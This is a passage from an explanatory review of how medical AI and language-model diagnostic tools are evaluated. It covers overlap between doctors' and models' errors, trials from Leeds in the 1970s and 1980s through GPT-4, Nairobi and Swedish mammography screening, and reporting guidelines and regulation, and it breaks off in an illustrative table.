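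Doctors and AI can still fail on the same patients, even when they fail for different reasons. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a mammogram study in which cancers that radiologists found difficult were also difficult for AI. The INTERNIST-1 figures suggest a similar pattern. They imply that the clinicians, the discussants or both missed 18 of the 43 diagnoses. The program missed 11 of those 18 but only seven of the other 25. If its errors had been unrelated to the doctors', it would have been expected to miss about 7.5 of the 18. Still, it made seven diagnoses that at least one of the two groups had missed.

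Amoei and colleagues recommend that each hospital measure this overlap before it adopts a language model. Doctors first diagnose a set of cases without help, and the model then diagnoses the same cases from the same information. In an invented example with 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 845 | 60 | 905 |
| Doctor wrong | 80 | 15 | 95 |
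| Total | 925 | 75 | 1,000 |

If the doctor's 95 errors and the model's 75 were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 of the 1,000 cases (0.095 × 0.075 × 1,000). Both are wrong in 15, so they tend to fail on the same cases. The model could still correct the doctor's other 80 errors. Another model with the same accuracy might make all 75 of its errors on patients whom the doctor also got wrong, and it could then correct only 20. A hospital that compared only the two models' accuracy would miss this difference.

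Those 80 corrections can be made only if someone recognises that the model is right. In another 60 cases, the doctor is right and the model is wrong. A doctor who always deferred to the model would make 75 errors, compared with 15 if every such disagreement were resolved correctly. Amoei and colleagues suggest sending disagreements to a second doctor who has not seen either answer.

They also cite a study by Zöller and colleagues on 2,133 written cases, in which doctors' errors differed more from the models' errors than the models' errors did from one another. By that measure, adding a model's opinion to a doctor's helps more than adding it to another model's. This advantage can disappear if the model is given the doctor's opinion before it answers. In a trial that Amoei and colleagues describe, the model gave every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second,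 compared with 3% when it answered first.

An audit of this kind needs many cases. Amoei and colleagues give the example of a hospital that accepts a model only if shared errors are clearly less than 1.2 times as common as expected by chance. At the error rates in the table, a model whose errors were unrelated to the doctors' would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. Few hospitals could get doctors to diagnose 20,000 cases without help and then establish the correct diagnosis for each, so most could detect only a large overlap in errors.

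## Trials in which doctors or patients use the system

To find out whether doctors consult a program and recognise when it is right, researchers have to let people use it and measure how well they do. The simplest design is to compare a hospital's results before and after it introduces the program. In a randomised trial, researchers choose at random who gets the program, so any other differences between the groups are due to chance.

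### The Leeds abdominal pain program

Sudden abdominal pain may come from appendicitis, which needs an operation, or from something harmless that soon passes. Tim de Dombal's group in Leeds built a program to help doctors tell the causes apart. It had data from earlier patients on how often each symptom occurs in seven conditions, and it used Bayes' theorem to calculate the probability of each condition from a new patient's findings. Hasman reports in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* that the group left out any finding that doctors interpreted differently from one another. The program did much worse when the group replaced the patient data with clinicians' estimates of the same probabilities.

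During 1971 the group ran the program on 304 patients in one surgical unit, without showing the doctors its output. Its first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 cases (91.8%), while the most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242 (79.6%). The surgeons operated unnecessarily on more than 20 patients for suspected appendicitis, but would have done so on six if they had followed the program.

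That study compared the program with doctors who never saw its advice. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, tested what happened when doctors used the program. More than 250 doctors at eight British hospitals took part. They compared 4,075 patients seen before the hospitals introduced the program with 12,662 seen afterwards.

| | Before | After |
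|---|---|---|
| First doctor's diagnosis correct | 45.6% | 65.3% |
| Diagnosis correct after tests and consultation | 57.9% | 74.2% |
| First doctor made no diagnosis | 14.0% | 2.0% |
| Inflamed appendix had already burst by the operation | 23.7% | 11.5% |
| Deaths | 1.20% | 0.92% |

The drop in burst appendixes matters most, because it suggests that patients who needed surgery got it sooner. The fall in deaths, which the study's abstract presents as a 22% reduction, could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34). Some of the gain in accuracy came from doctors giving a first diagnosis more often, since the team counted a missing diagnosis as an error. Among patients who got a first diagnosis, accuracy rose from about 53% to 67%.

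The program was far less accurate than in 1971. It was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases that doctors entered and that had a known final diagnosis, and in just over 70% once the team added cases that doctors had thought too obvious to enter. The surgical teams were right 74.2% of the time after tests and consultation. The 16-percentage-point improvement in their diagnoses is surprising given that the program was less accurate than they were, and suggests that something besides its advice also helped.

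### Separating the computer from the form

The program came with a structured form for the patient's history and examination, which would remind doctors to ask, for example, where the pain started. Some doctors also received regular feedback on their own accuracy. The staff or other conditions may also have changed over the three years, and people often work more carefully when they know researchers are watching them (the Hawthorne effect).

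A before-and-after study lumps all these causes together. Researchers can separate them with several groups of doctors working at the same time:

| Comparison | Effect it isolates |
|---|---|
| Form against usual practice | The form |
| Form and computer against form alone | The computer's advice |
| Form and feedback against form alone | The feedback |
| All three against form and feedback | What the computer adds for doctors who already get feedback |

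Researchers should randomly assign doctors to groups and observe all the groups equally closely. Randomly assigning whole hospitals may be better, because doctors on the same ward learn from one another.

Adams and colleagues did part of this at four of the hospitals, where they divided 112 doctors into four groups that all used the form. The first doctor's accuracy was 45.7% before the study, 56.7% with the form alone and 64.8% with the form and the computer. With feedback as well, every hospital averaged at least 68%. By these figures, the form added 11 percentage points and the computer another eight. But no group worked without the form, so its effect can be estimated only by comparing accuracy before and during the study. The team also does not report assigning the doctors at random.

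Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, reviewed 15 years of this research and found poor trial design, bias and selective reporting. Sutton credited much of the improvement to the forms and some to the feedback, and recommended that future work concentrate on the forms and feedback instead of the computer. The four-group results support Sutton's view of the form, but they give less reason to dismiss the computer, unless the groups that used it happened to contain better doctors.

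Hospitals in many countries later reported similar benefits, according to Hasman, but moving the program took a lot of work. Referral habits changed how common each disease was. Doctors also used the same medical terms differently, which could make the program's advice dangerous unless they were trained first. Despite the reported benefits, few doctors used the program regularly. It took five minutes per patient, or 75 to 100 minutes a day for a doctor who saw 15 to 20 patients.

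### Physicians with GPT-4

The best-known early trial of a language model is *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the team randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose cases with GPT-4 and their usual references, or with the references alone. Each physician had an hour for up to six cases. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, which was not a significant difference, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that physicians with GPT-4 took 519 seconds per case and the others took 565, also not a significant difference. Brodeur and colleagues later gave the same cases to o1-preview.

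With 50 physicians, the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The trial's lasting contribution is to show the gap between the model's performance and that of the physicians using it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial of a version of GPT-4 built for working with clinicians, describes one proposed explanation, that the physicians were not skilled or experienced enough at prompting.

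The gap does not appear in every trial. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, some of the same researchers tested 92 physicians on the five treatment cases that o1-preview later answered. Physicians with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, although only about a quarter of the physicians used GPT weekly or more. In a German trial by Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues (2026), *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with a language model were more accurate than the other students and the model alone. They also spent more time on each case, an average of 505 seconds with the model compared with 287 without it.

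### Certified software that saved time

Another trial led from Marburg, called ALLIANCE, tested doctors instead of students. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease* (2026) describes the preprint by Johannes Knitza and colleagues, who randomly assigned 82 physicians in Germany and Norway to diagnose three rare conditions with or without Prof. Valmed. This language-model system has been certified in Europe for medical use since March 2025. According to the trial's registration on Syfrah, the control group could consult anything except language models.

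Physicians with the software named the correct disease first in 33.3% of cases, compared with 35.0% in the control group. They took 94 seconds per case, while the control group took 206. When physicians listed up to three diagnoses, the correct one was among them in 49.2% of cases with the software and 39.2% without it, but this difference was not significant.

The trial also shows why a before-and-after comparison can mislead. All the physicians first gave a diagnosis without help. Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors’ diagnostic accuracy* (2026) reports that accuracy then rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the software and from 23.3% to 35.0% in the control group, so the gain came from taking a second look with any kind of reference. Without the control group, the software would have appeared to raise accuracy by 11 percentage points. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models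 for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) had physicians diagnose the same cases first without and then with a model's help. Their design cannot separate the effect of the model from the effect of a second look.

ALLIANCE does not rule out an effect of the software on accuracy. With only about 120 answers in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from roughly −14 to +10 percentage points, even if we treat the answers as independent. All three cases were rare diseases, and only about a quarter of the physicians were rheumatologists. The software alone was right just 33.3% of the time, so a more accurate system might have helped more.

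### Members of the public with chatbots

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults without medical training written scenarios, such as a sudden severe headache. They asked what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

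The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the full scenarios directly. People using the models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group did better, at a little under half, judging by the published odds ratio of 1.76. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while people in all four groups did so about 43% of the time.

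In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so some accuracy was lost because the model never suggested one. In 16 of 30 conversations that the team read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and only seven of those 16 people supplied more later. The remaining accuracy was lost after the model had mentioned the right condition. The models suggested 2.21 conditions on average, of which 34.0% were correct. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so they did hardly better than if they had picked at random from the model's suggestions.

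The models also made mistakes of their own. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

Tests without human participants did not predict these results. The models' scores on exam questions about the same conditions were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. When the team replaced the people with another language model playing the patient, the scores were higher and only weakly related to those of real people. This is a reason to be cautious about simulated patients in general. However, Bean's participants were also imagining their symptoms. Someone who is really ill might describe their symptoms more fully, or might be too frightened to. Newer models may also ask better questions.

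### Why the system's accuracy does not predict the pair's

| Trial | System alone | People without it | People with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 92% | 74% | 76% |
| Goh's later trial, treatment | 42% | 34% | 41% |
| ALLIANCE, first diagnosis | 33.3% | 35.0% | 33.3% |
| Bean and colleagues, relevant condition | 94.9% | Just under 50% | Under 34.5% |

The first column usually comes from a model that received a complete case written by a doctor. In use, somebody has to collect that information and type it in. They then have to decide whether to believe the answer, which makes the final accuracy depend on two further rates:

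accuracy of the pair = s × a + (1 − s) × b

Here s is the system's accuracy, a is how often the person ends up right when the system is right, and b is how often the person ends up right when the system is wrong. A person who copied every answer would have a = 1 and b = 0 and would score s, while one who ignored every answer would score the same as without the system.

*Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that measured both rates. They had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI program. They made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

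| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right (a) | Correct when it was wrong (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In the last 40 mammograms the suggestions were right 70% of the time. At these rates, the inexperienced radiologists would score 0.7 × 79.7% + 0.3 × 19.8%, or about 62%, which is worse than the suggestions alone. The very experienced ones would score about 71%. A system that was right 95% of the time would raise the inexperienced radiologists to 77%, unless its reliability made them check less and lowered their accuracy when the suggestions were wrong.

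The drop from a to b is one measure of over-reliance, which means that people accept advice they should reject. It can overstate the problem, because a system may go wrong mostly on cases that are hard for everyone. A better measure records each person's answer before they see the advice, then counts how often wrong advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. Under-reliance means keeping a wrong answer after seeing correct advice. ALLIANCE found signs of substantial over-reliance and little under-reliance. The physicians' confidence rose from 39% to 57% after they used the software, while their accuracy rose only from 22% to 33%.

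How much a system helps depends partly on who uses it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Doctors can also catch a system's errors. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, a randomised trial of AMIE, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented content in 6.5% of its responses, a figure that excludes any they did not notice. Cardiologists working with AMIE still made fewer errors overall.

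### Two studies in Nairobi clinics

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi where clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship, see most patients. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to check the electronic notes as the clinician writes them. A green mark means no concern, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert interrupts the clinician, who has to acknowledge it but can ignore the advice.

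*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied nearly 40,000 visits after Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. Physicians who did not know about the tool rated the notes from 5,666 visits. With the tool, diagnostic errors were 16% less common and treatment errors were 13% less common. The study's other figures imply that treatment errors occurred in about 49% of visits with the tool and 57% without it.

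These results depend on what clinicians wrote down. The tool prompts them to write fuller notes, and raters can score a fuller note higher even if the patient gets the same care. Errors fell most in history-taking, by 32%, which fits this explanation. Pairs of raters also agreed poorly on whether a visit contained an error (kappa 0.22 to 0.29). In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that chance could explain. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

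Penda also measured how often clinicians ignored the tool's advice by counting the visits that ended with a red alert unresolved. For comparison, it ran the tool silently in the control group. At first the rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so clinicians with the tool were often missing or disregarding its alerts. Penda then made the tool faster, coached the clinicians who had it and showed them how their rates compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% in the AI group and stayed at 40% in the control group. The reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13%, though the confidence intervals overlap.

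This suggests that training and encouragement matter, but the study shares the problem seen in Leeds. The AI group got feedback on their performance and the control group did not, so the study cannot separate the software's effect from the feedback's. A third group with coaching but no tool would have helped separate the two.

A second trial at Penda measured patient outcomes. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients, this time without extra incentives to use the tool. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%).

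After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), although the unadjusted figures slightly favour the control group. The likely reason for the difference is that the trial randomised clinicians rather than patients, which left the two groups with different mixes of clinics. One clinic, for example, supplied 585 control patients but only 90 in the AI group. After adjustment, the tool might prevent up to 13 treatment failures per 1,000 patients or cause up to one more.

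Assigning clinicians also makes the trial less informative than its size suggests, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results. Each clinician had about 91 patients in the analysis. Even if the correlation between results for patients of the same clinician were only 0.01, the correction used for MYCIN's ratings would reduce the effective sample size from 9,347 patients to about 4,900.

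The notes improved again. The odds that experts judged a recorded treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high with the tool. But antibiotic use for fever, malaria prescribing and the treatment of high blood pressure did not clearly improve. Better notes may bring benefits that take longer than 14 days to appear, or they may mostly describe the same care more fully.

An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red alerts and judged the advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. At least 289 of those must have been cases in which clinicians followed the advice partly, because the other two groups total only 427. A study that recorded only whether clinicians had responded to an alert would have missed these cases.

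### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial tested an AI program as part of a whole screening service. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard screening, where two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* reports that the program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

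Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

| | With AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
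| Cancers found in the following two years | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The main outcome was the rate of cancers that appeared after a clear screening. The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the control group (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The team had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, and the AI group met it because the upper end of the interval was just below 1.20. The interval also allows for an 18% increase in these cancers, so the trial does not establish the 12% reduction that ecancer reports. The trial does provide good evidence that the new arrangement is about as safe as the old one by this measure, and an earlier analysis found that it cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

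The gain in sensitivity needs careful interpretation because screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Many of the other extra cancers may be ones that standard screening would have found at the next round, and some may never have caused harm. Finding a cancer a round sooner could help the patient, but finding a harmless one leads to needless treatment. Results from later rounds should help to show how many there were of each kind. The AI group also had fewer invasive cancers (75 against 89) and fewer large ones (38 against 48) among those that appeared after screening, which is encouraging, though the numbers are small.

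MASAI used one AI program and one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately or highly experienced. Another screening service would need to check that its own radiologists do as well when most mammograms get only one reading.

### Loss of skill

Doctors who rely on a program for years may become worse at working without it. Researchers can measure this by testing how well doctors work unaided before they start using the program and again months later, and comparing them with doctors who never had it. Without this comparison, researchers can't tell whether a decline came from using the program or from something else, such as harder cases or a change in staff.

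A trial that measures doctors only while they have the program cannot detect a loss of skill. Agweyu and colleagues warn of this risk and cite an observational study of endoscopists that raised the same concern. The first Penda study found weak evidence that skill may improve instead. The share of visits in which the tool's first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group, while it stayed between 45% and 50% in the control group. Clinicians may have learned from earlier alerts and become better at their work, or they may have learned what to type to avoid an alert. Switching the tool off for some clinicians and rating their care would help distinguish these explanations.

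Trainees need a different test because they may never learn a skill that the program performs for them, so they have no earlier performance to compare with. Researchers would have to follow one group that trains with the program and another that trains without it, then test both groups without it.

### Rare harms and outdated models

Even a large trial may be too small to detect rare harms. Reviewers attributed no serious harm to AI Consult in Agweyu's trial. When no event occurs in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the event rate is about 3/n, or one in 1,560 for the 4,693 patients in the AI group. Penda has about 400,000 visits a year, so a harm at that rate would affect roughly 250 patients annually. The calculation assumes that reviewers would have recognised any harm the tool caused, which is difficult when a patient was already ill.

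Comparing deaths and hospital admissions avoids that judgment, but both are rare in primary care. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting a modest difference could require a trial with more than 100,000 patients. Hospitals therefore need to keep reporting and investigating harms after a successful trial.

Language models also develop faster than trials can be completed and published. The physicians in Goh's trial used GPT-4 in late 2023, and the results appeared in October 2024. Agweyu's trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and the journal accepted the paper in June 2026, when much newer models were already available. A better model might benefit patients more than the trial found. But its errors might also be rarer and harder to spot, and doctors may check it less often once they trust it more.

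Some of these findings should still apply when the models are replaced. A tool that takes five minutes per patient will still be too slow for a busy clinic, and a model can't use symptoms that nobody mentions. The rate at which people follow wrong advice is harder to generalize to a new model, because it depends on how convincing the advice is. A clinic network that already assigns its tool at random could measure this rate after an update by giving the new version to half of its clinicians first.

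## Reviews of validation studies and guidance on what they should contain

No single study can cover every question about a medical AI system. A reader study doesn't show whether doctors will use a program, and a trial may not show why a program failed to help. Researchers have therefore written guidance on what to test, in what order, and what to report. Others have reviewed hundreds or thousands of published studies to see what those studies tested and how well.

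### The MYCIN team's nine stages

*The Problem of Evaluation* lists six aspects of a program that developers should evaluate:

- the advice it gives
- the reasoning behind the advice
- the dialogue, including its wording, its explanations and the help it gives a confused user
- the equipment, since many doctors of the time did not want to learn to type
- technical efficiency, such as response time
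- cost effectiveness, including the time it takes from the user

The team thought that the dialogue was probably as important to a program's success as the quality of its advice. They also described nine stages of development, most of which involve some form of evaluation:

1. Design, with a statement of long-range goals
2. A first prototype, to show that the idea is feasible
3. Refinement, using informal test cases
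4. Structured evaluation of the program's decisions
5. Structured evaluation of whether users accept it
6. Extended use in one setting (field testing)
7. Follow-up studies of its usefulness on a large scale
8. Changes that allow wide distribution
9. General release, with plans for maintenance and updates

Many programs of the time never got past stage 3. A few, including MYCIN, reached stage 4, and essentially none had a formal evaluation at stage 5.

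The team advised developers to state at the design stage how they would measure success and failure, because these criteria can affect the design. If doctors will accept a program only when it explains its conclusions, for example, the developers have to store its knowledge in a form that allows explanations. Setting the criteria early also stops developers from later choosing whichever measure favours the program. But the team's own 90% target shows that an early criterion can be unrealistic, so it is safer to define success relative to clinicians' scores, as a non-inferiority margin does.

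The stages are ordered so that each study can build on the one before. The team reasoned that if doctors still reject a program that has passed stage 4, the problem must be something other than its advice. That holds only if the advice is as good in the new setting as in the old one. The Leeds abdominal pain program's advice was worse in a new setting, so researchers need to keep measuring accuracy at the later stages.

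*A methodology for evaluation of knowledge-based systems in medicine* (Clarke, O'Moore and colleagues, 1994) proposes a shorter scheme with four phases, covering the early prototype, the system's validity, its functionality and its impact. The phases form a repeating cycle, which suits language models better than a fixed sequence does because the models keep changing after release.

### How the current guidelines divide the work

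Researchers now have a separate guidance document for each type of study. Most are reporting guidelines, which are checklists of what a published study should state.

STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies that compare a program's diagnoses with a reference standard. Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published it as an extension of STARD, an older checklist for studies of any kind of diagnostic test. The plan for the project, *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies* (2021), argued that diagnostic accuracy was hard to compare between studies without such a guideline.

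*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items to report in studies of models that estimate the probability of a disease or a later event, such as sepsis. Researchers should justify the number of patients, explain how the test data differ from the development data, and give results with confidence intervals for important groups of patients. They should also describe any known health inequalities and the background of the people who judged the outcomes.

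Collins and colleagues avoid the word "validation" because it has two meanings. In medical research, "validation data" usually means data used to test a finished model, but in machine learning it can mean data used to adjust a model during development. A reader who confuses the two could mistake a result from development for an independent test.

*The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models* (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025) adapts this checklist to language models. It includes items on the model's version, prompt wording, temperature and the consistency of the output. If the model runs on a supplier's computers, researchers should give the date they used it. They should also give the dates of the oldest and newest text in the development and test data, which helps readers judge whether the development data could have included the answers. When people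 grade the output, researchers should report the graders' qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed.

DECIDE-AI is for the first small studies in which clinicians use a system on real patients. According to *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, it focuses on clinical utility, safety, human factors and preparation for larger trials. Human factors include whether users understand the output and what they do when they disagree with it.

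*Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the general checklist for randomised trials, including the instructions and skills that users need. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* (2026) notes that CONSORT-AI also covers the analysis of error cases. That review recommends recording from the start how clinicians check, override or act on a model's advice, instead of waiting until the model has proved accurate.

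*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) helps readers judge how far to trust a study of a prediction model. It has 16 questions about how developers built the model and 18 about how researchers tested it, covering the patients, the model's inputs, the outcome and the analysis. One question is whether the choice of patients produced a representative set. This would raise a concern about the early test of Google's eye-screening program in Thailand, because that test used only photographs good enough to grade.

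Data leakage happens when information from the development data gets into the test. For example, if developers put one X-ray of a patient in the training set and another X-ray of the same patient in the test set, the program may recognise the patient's ribs instead of the disease, and its score will be too high.

Readers judge applicability separately from the risk of bias. A study at a cancer centre may have a low risk of bias but be of little use to a general hospital with different patients.

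The table compares these documents with the MYCIN team's advice. The examples in the last column are not a complete list. The table also mentions CHEERS-AI, a guideline for cost-effectiveness studies.

| Component | In the MYCIN team's advice? | Current documents that cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use and users | Yes | TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM, DECIDE-AI |
| Reference standard | Yes | STARD-AI, TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
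| Blinded judgments | Yes | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| Human baseline | Yes | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Agreement between raters | Yes | TRIPOD-LLM |
| Effect of small changes, or consistency of output | Yes | TRIPOD-LLM |
| How people use the system | Yes | DECIDE-AI, CONSORT-AI |
| Analysis of errors | Yes | CONSORT-AI |
| Cost effectiveness | Yes | CHEERS-AI |
| Calibration | No | TRIPOD+AI, PROBAST+AI |
| Results for different groups of patients | No | TRIPOD+AI |
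| Data leakage | No | PROBAST+AI |
| Exact version of the system | No | TRIPOD-LLM, CONSORT-AI |
| Access to data and code | No | TRIPOD+AI, TRIPOD-LLM |

Most of the additions reflect changes in the technology. MYCIN's developers wrote its rules by hand, so they had no training data that could leak. Group bias is an exception, because hand-written rules can also give worse advice to some patients than to others, but the team's six aspects do not include it.

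### What a study can omit and still comply

Reporting guidelines require researchers to describe what they did, but a poorly done study can still comply. Collins and colleagues state that TRIPOD+AI does not prescribe how to test a model and is not a tool for judging quality. For example, a researcher who tests a program on 20 patients can follow the checklist by explaining that no more were available and reporting a very wide confidence interval.

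The most notable omission is the human baseline. None of the 18 questions in PROBAST+AI about testing a model concerns clinicians, so a study can be rated as having a low risk of bias without comparing the model with doctors. This makes some sense for a model that predicts a patient's ten-year risk of a heart attack, which doctors rarely estimate unaided, but less for a program that does a task doctors already do. TRIPOD-LLM includes an item on how researchers compared the model with people, but it only requires them to describe the comparison.

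TRIPOD-LLM is also weaker than TRIPOD+AI in places. Its main checklist doesn't require researchers to justify the number of cases or give confidence intervals for the model's performance. Only studies in real healthcare settings have to state whether they had a protocol (a plan written before the study) or were registered. Someone who tries ten prompts on exam questions therefore has to describe how they chose the prompt, but not whether they planned the analysis beforehand.

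Panels of experts chose the checklist items largely by vote. For TRIPOD+AI, 200 people responded to the second survey, and an item normally needed support from 70% of them. The item on involving patients and the public got 69%, but the organisers kept it for discussion and it is in the final checklist. The checklists therefore represent what experts think readers need to know, and the votes are not evidence that following a checklist leads to more reliable results.

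### What regulators require

Neither the US nor the EU has a general rule that developers must compare a medical AI system with doctors. Most AI devices in the US reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to another device already on sale. The Food and Drug Administration can also ask for clinical data. For programs that point out possible abnormalities on scans, its guidance describes reader studies that compare clinicians' performance with and without the program.

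US law also exempts some software that gives doctors recommendations if they can review the basis for those recommendations themselves. A language-model tool that meets the conditions doesn't need the agency's authorisation, even if its developer has little or no evidence.

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires a clinical evaluation of every medical device, including software that counts as one. The manufacturer must show that the device is safe, performs as intended and has an acceptable balance of benefits and risks, and must consider the available alternatives. The manufacturer also proposes and justifies how much clinical evidence is enough, and outside reviewers check this for all but the lowest-risk devices. The evidence may include a comparison with doctors, but the regulation does not always require one.

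Authorisation in either place is therefore weak evidence that a program matches doctors. A hospital that wants better evidence has to look for studies of the program.

### The imaging reviews of 2019 and 2020

Two reviews of image classifiers found that researchers rarely compared the programs fairly with clinicians. *A comparison of deep learning performance against health-care professionals* (Liu, Faes and colleagues, 2019) included 82 studies published between January 2012 and June 2019. Only 25 tested the program on external data, and only 14 of those tested clinicians on the same images.

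The team used the most accurate result from each of the 14 studies to calculate an average sensitivity of 87.0% for the programs and 86.4% for the clinicians. Average specificity was 92.5% for the programs and 90.5% for the clinicians. These averages suggest that programs and clinicians did about equally well, but each average combines results for different diseases and types of image. The programs' sensitivity ranged from 9.7% to 100% across the 69 studies with enough data to calculate it.

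*Artificial intelligence versus clinicians* (Nagendran, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 81 non-randomised studies that compared image classifiers with clinicians. Only nine were prospective, meaning they collected data after the study began, and only six took place in a real clinical setting. The comparison groups had a median of four experts. The reviewers judged 58 studies to be at high risk of bias. The abstracts of 61 studies stated that the program did at least as well as clinicians.

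At least 38 of the 81 studies therefore claimed that AI matched or beat clinicians and were also at high risk of bias (58 + 61 − 81 = 38). Their claims may still be true, since a reviewer usually can't tell how far a flawed design has distorted a result.

Nagendran and colleagues found only two published randomised trials of such programs and eight still in progress.

### What language-model studies test

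There are far more studies of language models. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 published between January 2022 and September 2025, an average of more than three a day.

| What the study used | Number of studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exam-style tasks | 1,704 | 37% |
| Simulated scenarios | 1,857 | 40% |
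| Real patient data | 1,048 | 23% |
| Real patient data in a prospective randomised trial (included in the row above) | 19 | 0.4% |

Because there were so many papers, Chen and colleagues used language models to help with the review. Small sorting errors wouldn't change the first three rows much, but they could change the last one. If 0.5% of the other 4,590 studies were wrongly left out of that row, the review missed 23 trials, more than the 19 it found. Even then, trials would make up less than 1% of the total. The count also leaves out some important later trials, including the one that measured patient outcomes at Penda's clinics in Nairobi.

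At least a quarter of the studies also had a sample size below 30, which is very small. If a model gets 24 of 30 cases right, its score is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 92%. A study of that size often can't distinguish a useful model from a dangerous one.

Testing for group bias seems to be uncommon. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published up to February 2024. Nearly all (95.4%) measured accuracy, but only 15.8% examined fairness, bias or toxic language, and 1.2% examined calibration and uncertainty. A more recent review, *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* (2025), applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine. Few addressed fairness or bias, and many left out details of the prompts.

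Bedi and colleagues found that only 5% of studies used real patient data, compared with 23% in the later review. Studies may have come to use real data more often, but the two teams searched different periods and may have defined real data differently, which could explain part of the increase.

### Why the averages are hard to interpret

Chen and colleagues also collected 1,046 direct comparisons between language models and people. The models did better in 33% of them. Some of the other 67% may have been ties, so people didn't necessarily do better in all of those. The result depended strongly on how realistic the task was and how much training the people had.

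A figure like this can even move in the wrong direction as models improve. In an invented example, researchers make 100 comparisons in an early year and 100 in a later one:

| | Exam questions: models win | Real patient records: models win | All comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early year | 40 of 80 (50%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | 42% |
| Later year | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 80 (20%) | 28% |

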